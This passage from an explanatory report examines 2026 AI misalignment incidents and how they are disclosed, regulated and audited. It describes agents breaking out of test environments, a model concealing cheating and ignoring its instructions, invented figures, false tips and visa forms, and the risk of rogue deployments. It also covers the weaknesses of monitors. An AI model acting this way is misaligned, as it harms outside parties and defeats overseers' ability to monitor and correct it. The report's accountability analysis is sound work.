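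The experts' case is strong wherever a model reached something outside its task. If OpenAI had blocked all outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved sites, the lake data and the workbook would probably have stayed inside. Separate storage for each training sample would have prevented models from sharing answers through the software store. In most of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic intends the model to have no internet connection and tells it so. Checking that the model really has no connection is one of the most basic controls.

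Anthropic has responded largely with controls of this kind. It has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. The break-ins happened in environments run by outside partners, so Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case. The agents used previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI could not have patched beforehand, and after the July repairs the agents quickly found another way out. But an unknown flaw in the software store would have mattered much less if the store had no route to the internet. OpenAI also failed to act on what its own team observed in May, an ordinary failure of incident response. A conventional security alert finally exposed the agents.

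Security controls are much less effective against dishonesty. A firewall cannot stop a model from planning in its reasoning to hide a mistake. The model that invented earnings figures did so after it failed to get the real ones, so blocking its search sooner might only have led it to invent them sooner.

Better tasks and instructions might reduce the number of attempts. Many of Anthropic's October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

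Cutting off internet access is also much easier in a test than in a product, since many customers want agents that can browse websites and fill in forms. In its October review, Anthropic announced no changes to web access in its customer products. The company has new safeguards that detect and block the behaviours it found, and in its test they stopped every reported case. Like OpenAI's replay, though, that test used only failures the company already knew about.

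## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how soon?

In September 2026, OpenAI published its six cases and a procedure for disclosing later ones. It was largely free to write its own rules. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no US federal law deals specifically with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to disclose it. California has a reporting law, New York will have one from January 2027, and the EU has two sets of rules. All of these rules mainly cover severe harm, which few of the known failures have caused.

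### OpenAI's voluntary framework

Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case of misalignment and ask the company to publish it. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, as The Indian Express reported. Investigators then work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

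| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, for example because OpenAI may have to notify another organisation | None |

Each report should explain what happened, any harm it caused, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has solved the problem, so reports should come out sooner than they used to. The rogue summaries, for example, became public 38 days after OpenAI found them. If that case had needed only a minor investigation, and the 12 business days had started at discovery, the target would have been 16 calendar days.

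The track without a target is likely to get the most serious cases. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, and the track is meant particularly for cases involving third parties. Complex investigations take time, but a company can warn a victim long before it finishes one, so a separate deadline for the warning would help.

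A more basic objection is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but said the process "remains internal and voluntary", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). An employee could now flag a case like the takeover of the German wiki, but OpenAI could still choose not to publish it, as it did then.

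After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it would develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a kind of failure missing from the reports didn't happen or OpenAI left it out.

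Technical staff have the final say on publication, according to ITPro. An employee who disagrees could presumably use OpenAI's general complaints channel, though this is still an appeal to the same company. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers concerns about the safety of its technology, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation.

OpenAI says the industry has no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment. Other developers have made some shared commitments, chiefly in the EU's code of practice and the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called the accord's principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

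### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rules | In force? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour limit, the police or another suitable authority) | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
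| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The national market surveillance authority | Each member state sets its own |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | None for breaking the code, but fines for breaking the AI Act |

#### California

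Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
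- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the developer has released it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the law, the risk counts only if the harm would come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

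This threshold is very high. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage seems very unlikely to have approached $1 billion. It would therefore probably have to be reported only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only one of the four that does not require actual harm, and the closest to what monitors look for. The rogue summaries, in which the model told itself to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating, might qualify, but only if they are judged to have raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, so California's law leaves companies some of the same discretion as OpenAI's framework. The main difference is that a developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement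 was reasonable and made in good faith.

The report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so researchers like those who found the wiki posts could file a report. All frontier developers must report, but the penalty for not reporting applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

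These reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will learn little from them. The authorities may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but companies may have redacted what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without names or individual details. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

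According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report. SB 53 lets employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The employer must not retaliate against them. LawAI says outside evaluators have no such protection.

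#### New York

New York's RAISE Act has a much shorter deadline but covers similar harm, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, its summary of the final changes, that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and ask for the same four pieces of information. The attorney general can seek penalties, but the law gives private individuals no right to sue, according to the firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

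The difference between 72 hours and 15 days may matter less than it seems, because both periods start only once the company has found the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip nine days after finding it, so it would have met a 15-day deadline, even though Claude had sent the tip 81 days earlier. A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between finding a failure and disclosing it. It may even discourage companies from looking for failures, because those that search their transcripts more thoroughly will have more to report.

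### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market. Their providers must report a "serious incident", which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

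- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than California's, because harm to one person can be enough. The normal time limit for reporting is 15 days after the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests. A provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

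*Article 73* of the EU AI Act also says that, before telling the authorities, a provider must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. AI companies tend to repair things quickly, which can destroy evidence. OpenAI, for example, wiped its agents' messages by rebuilding its software store.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is less clear whether the amendment formally moved the date of Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until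 the rules for those systems apply.

The code of practice for general-purpose models matters more at present. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025, and OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Anthropic and Google also signed in 2025, while Meta declined. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from a group of law firms, gives these deadlines for the most capable models:

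| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For incidents involving deaths or infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report.

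Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Following the code is an accepted way to comply. A provider that breaks the Act's rules on these models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Next Web cites the code to challenge OpenAI's statement that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The criticism is fair for break-ins, since the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face break-in a day after linking its agents to it, but a public statement is not the same as a report to the AI Office. OpenAI's statement is reasonable for most of the other cases, because a model that invents earnings figures or hides a mistake in its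 notes misleads its developer but does not necessarily cause any of the harms on the list.

### The White House's demand in October 2026

The US federal government also demands that companies notify those affected by an incident and repair the damage. A White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, after Anthropic reported that its models had submitted forms on government websites, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In one case, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

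According to RMF24's Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force told AI companies to report every incident immediately and to work with the institutions affected. It also expects them to make amends to anyone they have harmed and to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

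The demand covers far more than the state laws, since it requires neither an injury nor a particular amount of damage. But the task force did not name a penalty or explain how it would check that companies complied. The demand's legal status also seems weak. On 17 October, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said that it was still considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the earlier statement had not created a legal requirement. President Trump set up the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

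If the federal government introduces mandatory reporting, companies may not have to follow two procedures, because California can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the government. Members of Congress have also introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill's sponsor described it as a way to catch problems early.

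Some general US laws may apply to an AI incident. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people if a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products. None of these laws was written for AI, so whether they apply depends on the harm, not on how the model behaved.

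### A false form that injures nobody

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased agent in December 2026. The agent is supposed to practise filling in web forms, and it sends a city's health department a false complaint about food poisoning at a restaurant. An inspector notices that the restaurant closed years ago and deletes the complaint. A week later, the company finds the complaint in its transcripts.

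California's law would almost certainly not require a report. Nobody has died or been hurt, and a false complaint about a closed restaurant falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The agent did deceive the health department, but not its developer. New York's law is not yet in force, but it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, which suggests that it would not require a report in January either.

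A similar case in Europe would probably not have to be reported either. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the market, but this agent was unreleased and being tested. The code of practice would not require a report unless the complaint caused serious harm or involved a serious cybersecurity breach, and the agent only used a public form.

Of these government measures, only the White House's demand clearly covers the case. The company would have to tell the health department immediately and help it deal with the problem. If the company were OpenAI, an employee could also flag the case under the voluntary framework. OpenAI might put it on the track that has no deadline, because the case affected an outside organisation.

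Small changes to the case could lead to a different answer:

| If the agent had also... | A report might be due under... |
|---|---|
| deleted its own records to hide the complaint from the company's monitor | SB 53, but only if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| used a stolen password to enter the health department's systems | the EU code, within five days, if the breach was serious enough |
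| exposed the medical details of people who had made real complaints | state data breach laws |
| caused an open restaurant in the EU to lose its licence and go bankrupt | the EU code, within 15 days, if this counted as serious harm to property |

One false complaint from an AI agent wastes a few minutes of a public body's time, but an agent that runs thousands of times could overwhelm a small office, and the staff might never learn where the complaints came from. Most of the laws would require a report only after the consequences had become serious.

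### What public databases add

Public databases can collect incidents from many companies, even when the developer does not disclose them. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group news reports about the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically searching the news. The EU wants its reporting rules to fit with this monitor and the OECD's common reporting format, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

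Developers can use these collections to learn what can go wrong. A developer can look up a competitor's failure, write a grader for it and search its own traffic. The collections can also include accounts from victims, who may know about harm that never appears in a transcript. But most failures in training and testing stay inside the company, and enter a public collection only if the company discloses them or somebody outside notices, as happened with the wiki.

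The number of entries in an incident database is a poor guide to how often AI fails. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, listed incidents per use fell by a third. Changes in news coverage can distort the count even more. If journalists reported 1% of real incidents in the first year and 4% in the second, the true number fell from 10,000 to 5,000 while the number listed doubled.

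The count also depends on whether the editors treat Anthropic's 20 visa applications, for example, as one incident or 20.

California's annual summaries will not show how often models misbehave either. The one due in January could list no critical safety incidents even if models had misbehaved thousands of times without reaching the law's threshold.

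## Can outsiders check a provider's monitoring?

Most of what is known about how well these monitors work comes from the companies that built them. Anyone with an account can test whether a model has changed, but to judge the monitoring, outsiders need the company's documents or, better, time inside the company.

### What anyone with an account can test

After an auditor approves a model, the provider may replace it or an attacker may alter it. Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, point out that a provider who knows about an audit can swap in a well-behaved model and remove it afterwards. They suggest that a regulator pose as an ordinary customer and keep testing for as long as the model is in use.

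Repeated testing normally produces false alarms. An auditor who runs an independent test at the 5% significance level every day will probably get at least one false alarm within two weeks, even if the model never changes.

Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The null hypothesis is that the current model behaves like the original. For each prompt, the auditor gets a response from both models and scores them for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the original model's score b and the current model's score b′. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and updates it after each prompt:

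new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))

The function φ (phi) sets the bet, and a small neural network learns it from the earlier responses. If the models behave alike, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore raises an alarm only when the wealth reaches 20. To tolerate small changes, the auditor can divide each factor by e^ε, where a larger ε allows a bigger change.

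Suppose a bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when only the current model's response is toxic, and by 0.5 when only the original's is. If toxic responses have risen from 1% to 10%, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 90 prompts. Changes in rare behaviours take far more prompts to detect. If calculator hacking doubled from 35 to 70 per 100,000 turns, the test would need about 50,000 prompts, each sent to both models, even with the best possible bets and a scorer that made no mistakes.

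The auditor also needs the original model, or a store of its responses. This is easier with open-weight models, because the auditor can run an authentic copy and compare it with what a hosting company serves. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with kernel tests, which use a measure of how similar two texts are. A typical kernel test computes:

difference = average similarity within the copy's responses + average similarity within the service's responses − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

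If both come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. If responses from the same source have an average similarity of 0.6 and responses from different sources 0.5, it is 0.2.

A dishonest provider could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this into account. Its null hypothesis is that the served model behaves identically to the one the provider declares. The auditor fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, then tries to maximise the chance of detection with a limited number of paid requests.

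In a rank-based test, the auditor might collect one response from the service and 99 from the authentic copy for each prompt, then score all 100 and find where the service's response ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. The test statistic measures how uneven they are. The service answers each prompt only once, so the auditor's requests need not look unusual.

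A simplified version counts how often the service's response falls in the lowest ten ranks. Over 100 prompts, this should happen about 10 times. If the auditor raises the alarm at 16 or more, the false-alarm rate is about 4%. A replacement model whose responses fall there 25% of the time would trigger the alarm in about 99% of tests. But if the provider sends only a fifth of its requests to the replacement, the share falls to 13%, which would trigger the alarm in about 22% of tests. The auditor would need roughly 700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the replacement.

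Outsiders can learn very little about monitoring from these tests. A provider could switch off every monitor that runs only after the model has responded, and the responses would stay the same. An auditor can check whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, but not whether anyone at the company later reviews it. Replaying public conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did, has the same limitation, because it measures the model's failures and not whether the company catches them.

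Outsiders also can't send prompts to a model that only employees can use. Most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 arose in training or testing, which outsiders can't examine through a customer account. A test for exact equality flags harmless updates as well as dangerous ones, so someone still has to find out what changed.

### Reviewing the company's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a reviewer much more information. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. A company with poor monitoring can therefore still be right that the risk is low, provided its models are too weak to do much damage or are not disposed to do it.

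METR's October 2026 review came close to that conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, and the company will have to rely more on its monitoring.

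Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report. METR's reviewers saw them and concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have known this. The review partly fixes that problem, but readers have to take METR's word for what the examples imply.

METR relied on Anthropic's account and described its own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, none to its conclusions. The veto power is still a problem, because the public would not normally hear about a review that a company had blocked. METR expects different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get greater access.

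Anthropic had previously given METR drafts both with and without its redactions, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Seeing both versions lets a reviewer tell the public whether the redacted passages matter without revealing what they contain.

A review can also find faults in a provider's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

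Reviewers have a much harder time spotting something the company has also missed. Asking for the underlying records can help more here than reading a summary. Assembling transcripts for METR led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in, so the review exposed a gap in the company's scan before METR had read any of the missing transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the wider search that followed, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

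Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which also gives them a good reason to disclose weaknesses in their monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged in an October securities filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. But outsiders cannot learn from such a general warning how much traffic is unmonitored or how many cases the monitors miss.

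#### More access, more redactions

In November, METR published a study based on far more access. It spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and also interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The study examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not monitoring, but it shows how the evidence can change when reviewers see more of it.

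Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the agreement, METR could reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He was responding to the November study, not to the October criticism of Anthropic's monitoring.

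The redactions did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public documents have little chance of working out who is right.

### Working inside the company

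Reviewers with access to the models and the monitoring software can test some of a company's claims themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full chain of thought. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

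METR used this to assess whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. They investigated what the agents had done, focusing on 7 to 13 July, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

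The two organisations examined OpenAI's monitoring itself in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

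The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. To do so, they would have to repeat their tests on the new version.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and this time the reviewers could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood Research said they expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

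The pilot covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system while the researchers were there. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the monitoring in use at the time of the Hugging Face break-in than about the system OpenAI described in October. Two people working for three weeks can find serious faults, but they probably cannot measure how often a monitor misses something.

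The terms differ enough between these exercises that "independent review" can mean quite different things:

| Review | What the reviewers could use | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their full chain of thought and private information | Withdraw without explanation, or redact its own private information, but not veto the report |
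| METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Redact sensitive information, without the reviewers being free to disclose it |
| METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact private information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

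### The audits promised at the White House

So far, companies have decided whether to invite reviewers and what to show them. That may start to change under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

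The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts work in early January may have little to measure a company against except the company's own policies. Hiring an auditor by the deadline also doesn't guarantee that the first audit will be finished by any particular date. Since the commitments are voluntary, missing a deadline would not in itself break the law.

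Much will depend on how specific the monitoring standards are. A company could easily satisfy a rule that it must "monitor its models" by running a classifier on a tiny sample of the traffic. A more useful rule would require figures for how much traffic the monitors cover, how many known cases they catch and how quickly a person responds. Auditors could check these figures, and could compare them across companies if the companies defined them in the same way.

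An auditor also needs enough access to do the work and permission to publish the results. If a company can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and keep the report private, the audit may help the company find faults, but it gives the public little reason for confidence.

### Independence, secrecy and users' privacy

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to please that company. METR avoids this by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. But KSL reports that AI companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

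Besides the problem of money, a reviewer who depends on being invited back cannot push a company as hard as one with a legal right of access. METR says that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it ran the four-company pilot. It let companies withdraw silently, objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions and deserves credit for being open about these compromises.

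Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Reviewers who work at several companies could carry valuable information from one to another, and a detailed account of a monitor's blind spots could help somebody exploit them. These risks are a strong reason to keep a weakness private until the company has fixed it, but a much weaker reason to hide how many weaknesses there are or whether anyone has checked the repairs. They hardly apply to revealing that a company has redacted something important. METR could disclose this in its November study of Anthropic but not after the pilot at OpenAI.

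Outside checks can also conflict with users' privacy. To find out what a monitor has missed, a reviewer would ideally read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Nearly all of these would be innocent, and their users probably never expected an outside organisation to read them. Anthropic's pilot of Insights avoided this by giving researchers only the results, so the researchers could not check those results against the conversations.

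An auditor can avoid some of this by planting test cases. If the auditor secretly runs 60 agents that misbehave in known ways and the monitor flags all of them, then by the rule of three its recall on such cases is probably above 95%. Showing that recall is above 99% would take about 300 cases with no misses. Nobody has to read a real user's conversation, though the result applies only to misbehaviour that resembles the planted cases.

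Coverage should be easier to check. An auditor could compare the number of requests the company's servers handled with the number its monitors examined, broken down by product and internal team. The auditor would need only the counts, not the text of the requests. This comparison might have exposed several of the gaps described earlier, including tests at OpenAI on which the misalignment monitors were not running. The server counts would have to come from a system that the monitoring team does not control, or the same omission could affect both numbers.

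When customers hold their own encrypted records of conversations, as Anthropic's September arrangement allows, the company cannot show those records to an auditor. The auditor could test the scanning software on planted cases, but only the customer could let someone check what the software had missed in real use.
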